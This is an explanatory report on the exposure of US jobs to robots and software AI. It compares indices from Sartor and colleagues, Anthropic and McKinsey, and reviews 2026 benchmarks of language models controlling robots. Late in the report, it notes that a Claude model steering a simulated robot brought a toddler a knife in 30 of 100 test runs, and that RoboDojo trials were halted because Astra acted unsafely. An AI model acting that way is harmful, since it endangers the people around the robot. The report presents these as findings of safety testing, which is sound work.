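Sartor and colleagues' index shows why order is easier to get right. They had an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each pairing of a robot capability with a human ability from 0 to 4. To reduce the influence of any one answer, they had it respond as four different experts, among them a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist, five times each, and averaged the 20 ratings. They then weighted the results by how much each ability matters in an occupation and converted the occupation's score into a relative one:

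relative score = (occupation's score − average score) / standard deviation of scores

If the model rates everything half a point too high, every occupation's score and the average rise by the same amount. Subtracting the average removes the error, and the ranking stays the same.

Overestimating what robots can do would distort the percentage of hours exposed more than the ranking of jobs. If Claude is a little too ready to say that a robot can do a task, it may still rank packers above nurses, but the 74% will be too high. If robots can't do a quarter of the work that Claude placed in purpose-built settings, robot exposure would fall from 34% of hours to about 28%, and combined exposure could fall from 80% to about 74%.

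Mistakes about the setting would change the share of work that robots could do outside purpose-built sites, but not the 34%. If a third of the work in the structured category really needs such a site, that share falls from 11% to less than 8%. The apparent agreement with McKinsey depends on this distinction between settings, which is probably harder to judge than whether a robot can do the task at all.

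The model's errors could run in either direction, but there is some reason to suspect that it overestimates what robots can do. Much of what companies publish about robots describes successful demonstrations, and few companies publicize failed attempts. A model trained on such material might well infer a general ability from one good demonstration.

Over the past 50 years, pay and employment fell further in the jobs that Anthropic rates as more exposed to robots. This is some outside evidence for the ranking, but the pattern would look much the same if the true share of physical work were 50% rather than 74%.

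Garg and colleagues checked their ratings against an independent family of models and several older measures of exposure. Agreement with these makes it less likely that the results are an accident of one model or one set of instructions, but all the models could still share a mistake, perhaps because they were trained on the same descriptions of robots.

Testing robots directly would cost far more than the similar test Mertens and colleagues ran on language models. Researchers would need robots, tools and materials, and for half of all physical work they would also need a purpose-built site. It would be much cheaper to have robotics engineers who know what current machines can do judge a few hundred randomly chosen tasks, and this would at least show whether 74% is too high or too low.

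### The earlier figure of 47%

The best-known earlier estimate to include robots has a poor track record. In 2013, *The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerization, perhaps within a decade or two. The estimate covered mobile robots as well as software. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, then used a statistical model to extend those judgments to 702.

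The figure counts workers in occupations above a cut-off, so it isn't comparable with a share of hours. It also treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. A 2016 study for the OECD by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used survey data on what individual workers do and put the US figure at 9%. Many people in the occupations above the cut-off also spent time on tasks that machines couldn't do, such as dealing with customers or working in groups.

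Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that technology could automate, though many people read it as a prediction that those jobs would vanish. More Americans have jobs now than when Frey and Osborne wrote, thirteen years ago. Anthropic describes a similar case from trade research in its March study. According to a prominent estimate, about a quarter of US jobs were vulnerable to being moved abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had seen healthy employment growth.

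The newer robot estimates avoid the main fault of the 47% estimate because they rate tasks or activities and add up the time. They can still be misread in the same way, and the 80% figure is even more tempting to use as a headline.

### The work that remains unexposed

Anthropic estimates that about 20% of hours are work that neither software nor robots can do, while McKinsey estimates 43%. Anthropic describes that 20% as work that is highly interpersonal or requires physical skills today's robots don't have. Since only 12% of hours are physical work that robots can't do, at least 8 of the 20 percentage points must be nonphysical work.

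McKinsey's larger remainder is split almost evenly, with 22 points of physical work and 21 of nonphysical. Yee and colleagues estimate that about 15 of the 21 nonphysical points require social and emotional abilities, but only about 8 of the 22 physical points do. To do the other 14 physical points, robots would need better dexterity and more awareness of their surroundings, but not social or emotional abilities. Those 14 points are about as much work as McKinsey thinks robots can do now.

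Much of the physical work that current technology can't replicate is in what McKinsey calls people-centric occupations, which make up about a third of US jobs and include registered nurses and firefighters. Such work takes up about half of the hours in these jobs. If people in these jobs work average hours, it accounts for about 17 of the 22 points.

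## Which workers, industries and places robots would reach

The workers most exposed to robots are largely those least exposed to software AI. They tend to be men without a college degree who drive, build, make or move things, and they make up a larger share of the workforce in Kentucky than in New York. A national total such as 80% doesn't show which workers' hours are exposed to which technology, because it adds the two kinds of exposure together.

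The most detailed evidence comes from Sartor and colleagues, who scored 774 occupations, 250 industries and more than 3,000 counties for exposure to robots.

### How the scores work

The researchers used Google's Gemini to extract robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents about robotics and merge them into a list of 16, grouped into eight domains. The manipulation domain, for instance, has four capabilities: grasping, fine movements within the hand, using tools, and handling soft or unpredictable objects. Other domains include locomotion, perception and interaction with people.

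A language model then rated how closely each of these 16 capabilities relates to each of O*NET's 52 human abilities, giving 832 ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. For finger dexterity, fine movement within the hand scores 1, while flying and swimming score 0. An ability's total relatedness to robotics is the sum of its 16 scores. Spatial orientation has the highest total, at 11.75, compared with 7.00 for manual dexterity, 2.08 for stamina and 0.31 for written expression.

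The last step brings in the occupations. O*NET rates how important each ability is in an occupation and what level of it the job requires. An occupation's score is the average relatedness of its abilities, weighted by both ratings:

occupation's score = sum over abilities of (relatedness × importance × level) / sum over abilities of (importance × level)

In symbols:

E(o) = Σₐ R(a) · I(o,a) · L(o,a) / Σₐ I(o,a) · L(o,a)

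R(a) is the total relatedness of ability a, and I(o,a) and L(o,a) are its importance and level in occupation o, each divided by the maximum of its scale.

Suppose a job needs only manual dexterity and written expression, and dexterity has three times the weight of writing. Its score is (3 × 7.00 + 1 × 0.31) / 4, or about 5.3. If writing has three times the weight instead, the score falls to about 2.0.

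A job scoring 5.3 relies more on abilities related to robotics than a job scoring 2.0, but the score doesn't mean that robots could do 53% of the job. Sartor and colleagues convert these numbers to relative scores, which run from −2.38 to 2.11, with 0 meaning average exposure, not none. The scores wouldn't change if robots became better at everything.

The scores are an upper bound because the language model was told to assume that the robot already has the capability in question and to ignore cost, reliability and regulation.

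A second language model produced a similar ranking, with occupation scores that correlate at 0.98 with the first set. The check against human judgment is much weaker, because it used only seven people, who rated 50 of the 832 pairs.

The researchers built a crude version of the ranking that gives 1 to each of O*NET's 19 physical and movement-related abilities and 0 to the rest. Its correlation with the full version is 0.93, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. This suggests that most of the ranking comes from O*NET's record of which jobs are physical, rather than from the robot capabilities. Errors by the language model are therefore unlikely to change the ranking much, but the ranking also contains only a little information about robots in particular.

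### The most and least exposed jobs

Pile-driver operators have the highest score. The top 20 also include sewing machine operators, logging equipment operators, forklift drivers, heavy truck drivers, crane operators and bus drivers. About two thirds of the 20 jobs involve steering a vehicle or a large machine, because the relatedness totals are high for spatial orientation and depth perception and low for stamina and strength. For the same reason, airline pilots rank 14th, far higher than they would under the crude alternative, while dancers and fitness trainers rank lower than they would under it.

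Of the 20 lowest-ranked occupations, 18 are college teachers in subjects such as history and political science, and the other two are telemarketers and door-to-door sellers.

For each industry, Sartor and colleagues average the scores of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each. Logging ranks first, followed by trucking, coal mining, urban transit and charter buses. Warehousing ranks 20th of 250 industries. Legal services rank last, and insurance agencies and junior colleges are also near the bottom.

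### Pay, education and sex

To see who holds the exposed jobs, the researchers sorted occupations by pay, education and other characteristics, and divided each list into 20 equal-sized groups. The table gives the average robot score in the lowest and highest groups.

| Occupations sorted by | Score in the lowest group | Score in the highest group | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | +0.23 | −0.65 | −0.42 |
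| Required education | +0.85 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Creative ability | +1.29 | −1.07 | −0.85 |
| Share of women | +1.11 | −0.48 | −0.55 |

Pay has the weakest relationship with robot exposure of the four. Exposure is lowest in the best-paid occupations, but only slightly above average in the worst-paid ones. Some low-paid work, such as personal care, has an average score, and a few highly exposed jobs, such as flying airliners, pay very well. Education is a much better guide to robot exposure than pay.

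The figure for creative ability is the most striking, but part of it probably comes from how the scores are calculated. The researchers measure creative ability as the share of a job's total ability weight that goes to originality and category flexibility (being able to group things in different ways). They calculate the robot score from the same O*NET weights, so a job with more weight on creative abilities has less left for the physical ones that raise its robot score.

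Exposure is strongly related to workers' sex and less so to their race. It falls modestly as the share of Asian workers in an occupation rises, and shows no clear trend with the share of white or Black workers.

Robot exposure is also higher among men, people with less schooling and lower earners under Anthropic's task-by-task method. The two studies define exposure quite differently, so their agreement makes this pattern reasonably secure.

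Exposure to language models, by contrast, is higher in occupations where most workers are women, according to Cerquitelli (2026). *When AI Enters the Workplace, Who Faces Greater Risks?* also finds that in male-dominated occupations, mostly skilled, well-paid jobs are exposed to AI, whereas in female-dominated ones exposure is about as high in low-paid jobs as in high-paid ones. Low-paid men have therefore been relatively sheltered from AI so far, but robots would expose the kind of work they do. Women in low-paid office jobs are already exposed to software, and robots would add little to that exposure.

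### Different jobs from software AI

Sartor and colleagues compare their robot scores with an index of exposure to language models that Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built from the same O*NET abilities. They could match 682 occupations, which they grouped into 22 job families. The two indices rank the families in almost exactly opposite order, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
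|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 1.07 | −0.96 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Installation and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
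| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |
| Education and library | −1.45 | 1.02 |

The shared method itself makes a strong negative correlation likely. Both indices spread an occupation's weight over the same abilities, so more weight on reasoning and writing raises one score and tends to lower the other.

Other measures built in different ways show the same pattern. Robot scores also correlate negatively with the 2023 task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Sartor and colleagues use worker evaluations by Mertens and colleagues to estimate that language models can complete about 12% of tasks in construction and extraction without human edits, compared with 52% in computer and mathematical jobs. Nearly all the difference comes from the share of tasks a model could speed up, since the share of answers that workers accepted varies much less between job families.

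Robots would therefore add exposure mainly for workers who have had little of it, rather than for office workers. Very few job families score low on both indices. Personal care is slightly below average on both, and healthcare practitioners are close to average on both. These scores are relative, so a below-average family could still have a lot of exposed work.

### Places

About 18% of US workers are in industries with high robot exposure, compared with 43% in industries with high AI exposure. "High" here means more than half a standard deviation above the average industry. The AI share is larger because the industries most related to language models employ many more people than those most related to robots, such as logging and coal mining. It doesn't follow that language models could do more than twice as much work as robots.

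The 18% figure also leaves out many exposed workers. Hospitals and schools employ many people but have low average scores, so a hospital laundry worker is counted in a low-exposure industry, while an accountant at a trucking company is counted in a highly exposed one. If one counts by occupation instead, the five job families with the highest robot scores employ about 24% of workers in the matched occupations.

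The share of workers in highly robot-exposed industries varies a lot between states:

| Place | Workers in highly robot-exposed industries |
|---|---|
| Wyoming | 31% |
| North Dakota | 28% |
| Kentucky | 24% |
| Indiana | 23% |
| New York | 12% |
| District of Columbia | 7% |

Robots would affect large numbers of people in Kentucky and Indiana, and fewer in Wyoming and North Dakota, which have small workforces. In New York City, by contrast, 62% of workers are in industries with low robot exposure and 58% are in industries with high AI exposure. Washington, Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area look similar.

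The local scores are calculated from each county's mix of industries in 2019, as if each industry employed the same mix of occupations everywhere. But a manufacturer might keep its managers in Boston and its assembly workers in Indiana, so the true gap between office cities and factory towns is probably wider than the scores show.

### Which robot capabilities matter most

Sartor and colleagues also tested how much each capability affects the ranking by removing one at a time, recalculating every score and measuring how far the average occupation moved. Removing the ability to physically assist and work alongside people had the largest effect, but it moved the average occupation by only 2.5 percentile points. Moving over the ground came next at 1.9, then grasping and general reasoning about tasks at 1.5 each. Removing touch and force sensing moved the average occupation by just 0.4 points.

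Removing a whole domain of capabilities has a much larger effect than removing a single capability. Without manipulation, the average occupation moves by 11.6 percentile points, and 36% of the jobs in the most exposed tenth drop out of it. The effects of removing the four manipulation capabilities one at a time add up to only 4.6 points, because the four overlap. For example, all four have the top score for manual dexterity, so when one is removed, the other three still connect robots to jobs that need dexterity.

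Manipulation's lead over locomotion depends partly on how finely the researchers divided each domain. Manipulation has four capabilities and locomotion only two, so manipulation counts for more in the sum. When every domain has equal weight, manipulation still leads, but only slightly. Removing it moves the average occupation by 17.5 points, compared with 16.9 for removing locomotion.

If robots' hands are a weak point today, better hands could open more jobs to robots than improvements to any other part. The test can't show how close such progress is. It also treats each capability as useful by itself, although many jobs need several at once. For example, a robot needs both a good grip and steady footing to carry a sheet of drywall up a staircase.

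### Where the measures disagree

In 2019 the economist Michael Webb measured robot exposure by comparing the wording of robot patents with O*NET's task descriptions. An occupation scored high if its tasks overlapped heavily with the patents. These patents mostly describe older factory robots, but across 332 occupations Webb's ranking still correlates at 0.79 with that of Sartor and colleagues and at 0.70 with Anthropic's.

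This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because much of the correlation comes from all three rankings placing physical jobs above desk jobs, which is easy to get right. The measures differ on the harder question of which physical jobs robots can do.

The rankings from Sartor and colleagues and from Anthropic have a correlation of 0.78 across all 774 occupations. Dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists are among the largest disagreements, scoring high in Sartor and colleagues' ranking and near zero in Anthropic's. Sartor and colleagues base their ranking on abilities, and dentistry takes steady hands and precise movements, which are among the abilities most related to robotics. Anthropic counts only tasks that robots have already demonstrated. Bank tellers and casino cashiers score higher in Anthropic's ranking, presumably because machines that count and dispense cash already exist.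 Installation and repair is among the most exposed job families in Sartor and colleagues' ranking, but Anthropic finds that robots can do little of the work in general repair jobs.

Yee and colleagues at McKinsey take a third approach and sort about 800 occupations into seven groups by the share of the work that people, software agents and robots could each do with existing technology.

| Who could do most of the work | Share of US workforce | Average pay | Examples |
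|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34% | $71,000 | Registered nurses, firefighters |
| Agents | 30% | $70,000 | Accountants, software developers |
| People with agents | 21% | $74,000 | Sales representatives, secondary school teachers |
| Robots | 8% | $42,000 | Stockers, welders, cooks |
| People with agents and robots | 5% | $60,000 | Medical assistants, correctional officers |
| Agents and robots | 2% | $49,000 | Machine setters, bakers |
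| People with robots | Under 1% | $54,000 | Insulation workers, drywall installers |

The jobs that robots could mostly do are the worst paid of the seven groups, in line with the other two studies. According to Yee and colleagues, physical tasks take up more than half of working hours for about 40% of the US workforce, but only about 10% of workers are in jobs that robots could mostly do, alone or together with agents. A physical job can rank high in the index from Sartor and colleagues and still be in the large group of jobs that McKinsey expects people to keep doing.

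All three studies find driving highly exposed to robots. Heavy truck drivers are seventh in the ranking based on abilities, Anthropic rates driving and warehouse jobs as highly exposed, and McKinsey describes drivers as workers whom robots could in theory almost fully replace. Forklift drivers and stockers in warehouses are similarly exposed. On technical grounds, driving and warehouse jobs would be the safest predictions for which physical jobs robots will change first.

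The most important disagreement is over construction, which Sartor and colleagues rank as the most robot-exposed of all 22 job families. McKinsey expects people to keep doing most of the work of drywall and insulation installers, with machines that add strength and precision. Both studies treat this work as overwhelmingly physical, and McKinsey estimates that physical tasks take up 81% of working hours in the group that includes these installers. But Sartor and colleagues assume a capable robot, while McKinsey judges existing machines.

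Some of the disagreement may also come from treating construction as a single kind of work. Most of the construction jobs in the top 20 involve operating pile drivers, cranes and paving machines. An operator in a cab controls one machine with a limited set of movements, while a drywall installer measures, cuts, lifts and fits boards in rooms that are all slightly different. A robot that could replace the operator might not be able to do any of the installer's work.

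## What AI changes in robots, and what they still cannot do

Whether a robot could take over a drywall installer's work depends largely on whether it can handle an unfamiliar room. Many factory robots can't even handle a part that arrives two centimeters out of place. Developers are trying to fix this with robot foundation models, large models trained on data from many robots and tasks. Since September 2026, a few general-purpose language models have also proved able to control robots directly, which hardly anyone expected. The best of these systems interpret instructions and plan their steps well, but they are slow and do badly at work that requires finger dexterity.

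### From fixed routines to learned movements

To program a conventional industrial robot, an engineer guides the arm through a series of positions and stores the joint angles at each one. The arm then repeats the sequence thousands of times, accurate to a fraction of a millimeter. The program holds only positions, so if a car door hangs too far to the left, the arm welds the wrong spot. The factory needs clamps and conveyors to put every door in the same place, and an engineer must reprogram the arm whenever the product changes. With a camera, the robot can correct for small shifts, but only the kinds the engineer planned for.

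A robot foundation model takes in camera images, the current position of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "put the plate in the rack," and outputs about a second of movement. After the robot makes that movement, the model uses new camera images to produce the next second. If the plate slips, the new images show it, and the model can respond even though nobody planned for the slip.

Most of these are vision-language-action models. According to *JustRUA* (2026), they start with a model already trained on images and text, then learn control from large robot datasets. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the breakthrough to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. This model wrote out movements much as it wrote words, representing each number in a movement, such as how far to shift or turn the gripper, as a piece of text. In Google's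 tests, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time in situations missing from the robot recordings, compared with 32% for its much smaller predecessor. It had learned from the web what many objects were, including some that no robot had handled.

A large model takes time to answer, so developers usually split the job. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes how a language model decides what should happen next and a faster program, called a policy, turns that decision into movement. The same paper tests whether a language model can act as the policy itself. Most models cannot. But according to the summary in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first among the public entries on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot manipulation, while other leading language models succeeded in fewer than 2% of trials.

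OpenAI did not present Astra as a robot model. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the launch material showed Astra building 3D models of a house and a car transmission, which made people wonder whether it could also control a robot. The following week, an OpenAI employee had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm.

Astra still needs conventional control software beneath it. In a pilot test in *VICTR* (2026), it received the instruction, images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the measured position of the arms, then sent one to three seconds of movement at a time. Astra chooses where the gripper should go, and the control software works out the joint angles. This works for an arm at a table, which can pause while the model computes, but a walking robot needs commands without delay. When someone had Astra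 steer a four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, the robot ran for only five seconds because the model couldn't keep up, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

### Where the training data come from

Recordings of people steering robots are the most useful because they include the movements the model will later have to produce. An operator wears a headset or moves a matching pair of arms, the robot copies the motion, and a computer saves the camera images and every movement. Collecting this data is slow, since an hour of it takes at least an hour of somebody's time.

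Simulation is much faster, because thousands of virtual robots can practice at once. It has worked well for walking but less well for hands. Cloth, cables and the friction between a fingertip and a plastic bag are hard to simulate, so a grip that holds in simulation may slip on a real robot.

Video of people at work is by far the largest source of training data for robots. A model can learn from it to open the dishwasher before loading it. But a video doesn't record how hard the person squeezed a plate, and a human hand has different joints from a gripper.

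Developers can get more from scarce recordings by pooling them across robot types. In 2023, Google DeepMind and a group of university labs combined more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in the Open X-Embodiment project. At labs with little data of their own, a model trained on the pool succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those labs had been using. Pooling may help because much of a skill doesn't depend on the robot's body. Any arm that lifts a mug has to approach it, close around it and raise it without tipping it. Pooling presumably helps less with skills that depend on the details of a particular hand.

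Even so, specialized models depend on what they were trained on, which *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) argues limits them in unfamiliar tasks and places. A new site therefore often requires more training. 刘 (2026), in *机器人“上班族”都能做哪些工作？*, describes how a Beijing robotics center trained a robot to check infrared thermometers. The robot imitated an experienced inspector demonstrating the standard procedure, and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score) then made it steadier. The center's staff say the robot can run around the clock and checks more than three times as many thermometers a day as a person. If they are comparing a 24-hour robot with an inspector on an eight-hour shift, the robot is only slightly faster per hour.

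Adaptation without retraining would save a lot of this effort. In *VICTR*, a policy looks up relevant moments from ten demonstrations while it works. Plain-language instructions sometimes work too. In one test reported in Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. Once the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both arms. But in the RoboDojo tests, showing Astra one demonstration lowered its success rate.

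Part of the work of setting up a robot at a new site is ordinary engineering, such as connecting a computer to the robot's sensors, and AI has become very good at that. In August 2025, Anthropic staff gave teams of colleagues this kind of job with an off-the-shelf robot dog. The Claude model of the time couldn't manage even the connection on its own. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later, a newer Claude working alone was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team at everything the teams had completed. AI sped up the work of getting the robot running, but the robot itself moves no faster than before.

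### How the leading systems performed in 2026

In late November, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a good test of how AI handles new surroundings. Each language model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then had ten scored attempts, each with a new room, lighting and layout.

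GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest version, did best, with 61 successes in 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 had 43. Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings. It also walked to its goal every time, as did every other model. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in only 21 of 60 attempts at the other six, which include pouring water and carrying a box to a shelf. The models did poorly at simple household chores. In 90 attempts, all the models together got five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

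Huxiu reports a similar split for the original GPT-6 Astra controlling a robot arm. The table puts the two sets of results together.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal without moving a package | All models tested | Every attempt |
| Fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor | GPT-6.2 Astra | 10 of 10 |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack | All models tested | 5 of 90 |
| Put a pile of laundry in a washing machine | All models tested | None |
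| Put a block in a bowl | GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 |

Specialized models are still better at handling objects. RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, compared four leading language models with a specialized policy called Paimon. According to Wallstreetcn, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 76% overall, and the language models were clearly better than specialized policies at following instructions and judging space. But all four did worse than Paimon at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. *VICTR* similarly concludes from its pilot test that Astra plans well and that physical execution is the bottleneck.

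All these scores depend on how the researchers connect the model to the robot. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, tested several ways of doing this on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded 25% of the time on an easy test when it could only choose from ready-made movements. It reached 90% on a harder test when it could look through the cameras and direct the arms itself, compared with 30% for conventional control software. A low score may therefore be partly due to a poor connection between model and robot, and the dishwasher result could improve without a better model.

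Few of these tests compare the robot's speed with a person's, but language models are clearly slow. In one set of RoboColiseum trials, the average run took 32.5 minutes, for tasks a person could presumably finish in a few minutes at most. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58 minutes. A Chinese robot that 刘 describes is far quicker, but it only sorts parcels, which a belt brings to it. It handles 1,200 an hour, or one every three seconds, and uses a five-fingered hand to turn over those lying label down.

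### Why physical work is hard

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals see, balance and grasp, but hardly any time to refine arithmetic. These old skills feel effortless because the brain does so much of the work unnoticed. They also vary little from person to person, unlike the ability to prove theorems, which very few people have. Most adults can carry a full cup across a room about equally well.

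Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, applied the paradox to US jobs. Three language models rated about 19,000 O\*NET tasks from 0 to 2 on four factors. One was how much people's performance varies, as a sign of how little evolution has refined the skill. The others were how much digital data exists, how far the task depends on know-how that people can't put into words, and whether the brain is naturally better at it than a neural network. Schaal averaged the four and counted an occupation's core tasks double:

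exposure = sum over tasks of (weight × average of the four ratings) / sum of the weights

Management, technical and scientific jobs score highest for exposure, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs score lowest. The lowest-scoring occupations include riggers, power-line installers and quarry workers who split rock.

This nearly reverses the ranking by Sartor and colleagues, who put construction at the top for robots. The two rankings are compatible because Sartor and colleagues assume a capable robot and ask which jobs would need its abilities, whereas Schaal asks which tasks are hard for AI to learn. Together, they suggest that capable robots are hardest to build for the jobs where they could do the most work.

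Schaal's index is weaker evidence than it appears. It correlates at 0.72 with the 2023 software ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so it may largely measure whether a job is done at a computer. Schaal also acknowledges that examples in the rating instructions, such as debugging software, might have influenced the index.

Touch is the clearest case of a skill that people take for granted. A block can land anywhere in a bowl, but a puzzle piece has to be within a millimeter or so of its gap, and the fingers hide that gap from the camera at the last moment. People press lightly, feel the edge catch and slide the piece in. Rodney Brooks, a cofounder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, emphasizes touch in the 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person picked up and lit a match in about seven seconds, but took roughly four times as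 long with numbed fingertips. Most robots have less feeling than the person had with numbed fingertips.

Robots can also misread their surroundings. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues described everyday situations to Claude models in text, the models nearly always acted safely. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand what was around the robot, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate in a real home would probably be much lower. On RoboColiseum, noisy images or a partly covered lens lowered every language model's score, and a dusty warehouse could have the same effect.

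Rare failures are another limitation. A parcel robot that succeeds 99% of the time still makes 12 mistakes an hour when handling 1,200 parcels an hour, and someone has to stand nearby to fix them. Errors also add up within a task. If a job has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

Current tests are far too small to detect rare failures. A robot that succeeds in 19 of 20 attempts could have a true failure rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly a quarter. To be reasonably sure that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts, testers would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. The RoboDojo researchers had to stop their trials on real robots because Astra's actions were unsafe.

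### Will more data bring dexterity?

Many robotics companies expect larger models and more data to improve robots' dexterity, as they improved AI's use of language. In November 2025 the startup Generalist AI reported that its robot model kept improving predictably as the training data grew, up to 270,000 hours of recordings. Some executives go much further. In Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*, the head of Neura Robotics, a robot maker, forecasts that robots will take over all physical tasks within two to five years. That forecast is hard to take seriously because the best language models can't load a washing machine, and the company has a financial interest in promoting robots.

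Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument against a quick breakthrough. In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, he estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. Robots have far less training data. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours come to about 31 years, and 10,000 robots recording day and night would need a decade to collect 100,000 years of data. Goldberg doubts that simulation or video can make up the shortage for robot hands, for the reasons given earlier.

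The comparison with reading time is crude, because an hour of robot data holds different information from an hour of text, and nobody knows how much robot data is needed for dexterity. Astra's results also count against the argument. A model with no special robot training beat models trained on large robot datasets, so much of what a robot needs to know can evidently come from text and images. This seems true of understanding the scene and planning the steps, but less clearly true of grip and force, where Astra is weakest.

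Some companies train humanoid robots on videos of people, but Brooks thinks that even a vast number of videos would leave out touch, the sense that matters most for using hands. Brooks argues that AI learned to handle speech and images from data that engineers already knew how to capture well, and that there is no comparable tradition for recording touch.

Vision must be enough for some delicate work, because people who steer robots often feel nothing through the controls and can still fold a shirt by watching the screen. But they tend to be much slower than people using their own hands, as the match experiment would suggest. A robot that relies on sight might do many of these tasks but too slowly to be worth using.

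The latest results give the optimists more support. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, combines many benchmarks into an index. Its report *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows no measurable progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, and then a 21-fold rise in the top system's odds of success in three months. If Brooks were entirely right, we wouldn't expect models that learned mainly from text and images to improve this much. But the rise started from a low base, and Playground also finds that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

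Goldberg doesn't claim that the gap will never close. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work now and letting them collect data on the job, as Waymo's self-driving cars do and the parcel robots could. Both camps therefore expect learning to matter, and differ mostly over how long it will take and how much engineering robots will need in the meantime. Their commercial interests also differ. Goldberg and Brooks aren't neutral either, since both have cofounded companies that sell more specialized warehouse robots.

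On the evidence so far, the sceptics seem to have underestimated how much robots could learn from text and images, but they are still right that robots lack general dexterity. Robots would gain it within two or three years only if the autumn's pace of progress continued and carried over from benchmarks to real workplaces.

### Two percent a year

Past progress was slow. Anthropic finds that the physical work beyond robots' reach has shrunk by about 2% a year. What is left takes up about 12% of all US working hours, so the gain in the next year would be about a quarter of a percentage point. As the remainder shrinks, so does the yearly gain:

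remaining share after t years = 12% × 0.98^t

The remainder would halve in about 34 years. The table shows the effect of faster rates, starting from the 34% of hours that robots can do today.

| Share of the remaining work gained each year | Years until half is left | Hours robots could do after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | 36% |
| 5% | 14 | 39% |
| 10% | 7 | 42% |
| 20% | 3 | 45% |

The 2% is a rough average. 中村 (2026) points out in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか* that Anthropic inferred some robot abilities from examples of similar work. The study also came out less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so it can hardly reflect the progress since then.

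Even a tenfold increase in the rate would add only about 11 points in a decade, because physical work makes up 46% of hours and robots can already do 34 of those 46 points in some setting. There is far more room to expand where robots can do this work, since about 23 of the 34 points depend on purpose-built places. If better models let robots do half of that work in ordinary, orderly workplaces, the share they could do without a rebuilt site would double, from 11% of hours to about 22%. The headline figure would stay at 34%, because it already includes that work.

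Whether a robot is useful to an employer often depends on the setting. A robot that can weld on a production line can't necessarily weld at a building site, where someone also has to line up heavy parts, reach awkward spots and check the finished joint, as 中村 notes of welding in general. A robot that could do all this in an unfamiliar place would make it possible to automate work that can't be moved into a factory, such as building repairs. 최 lists human-like handling and coping with site conditions among the obstacles from Anthropic's study.

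Driverless cars were slow to move into open settings. Five driverless vehicles finished a desert race in 2005, but Waymo didn't open rides without a safety driver to the general public until 2020. Robots with hands might take less time because they can build on existing models, but they face a wider range of tasks than a car does.

Playground's index may be an early sign of a break from the trend. It compares each system with π0, a robot model from 2024. In November 2026 the odds that the best system would beat π0 were 104 to 1, more than nine times the odds three months earlier. Over the whole previous year they had risen only 2.4-fold. The ninefold rise means that the best system's win rate against π0 went from roughly 92% to 99%, not that robots became nine times as capable. Playground also counts tasks, which is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best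 system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43% in those three months, after rising from 17% to 25% over the previous year.

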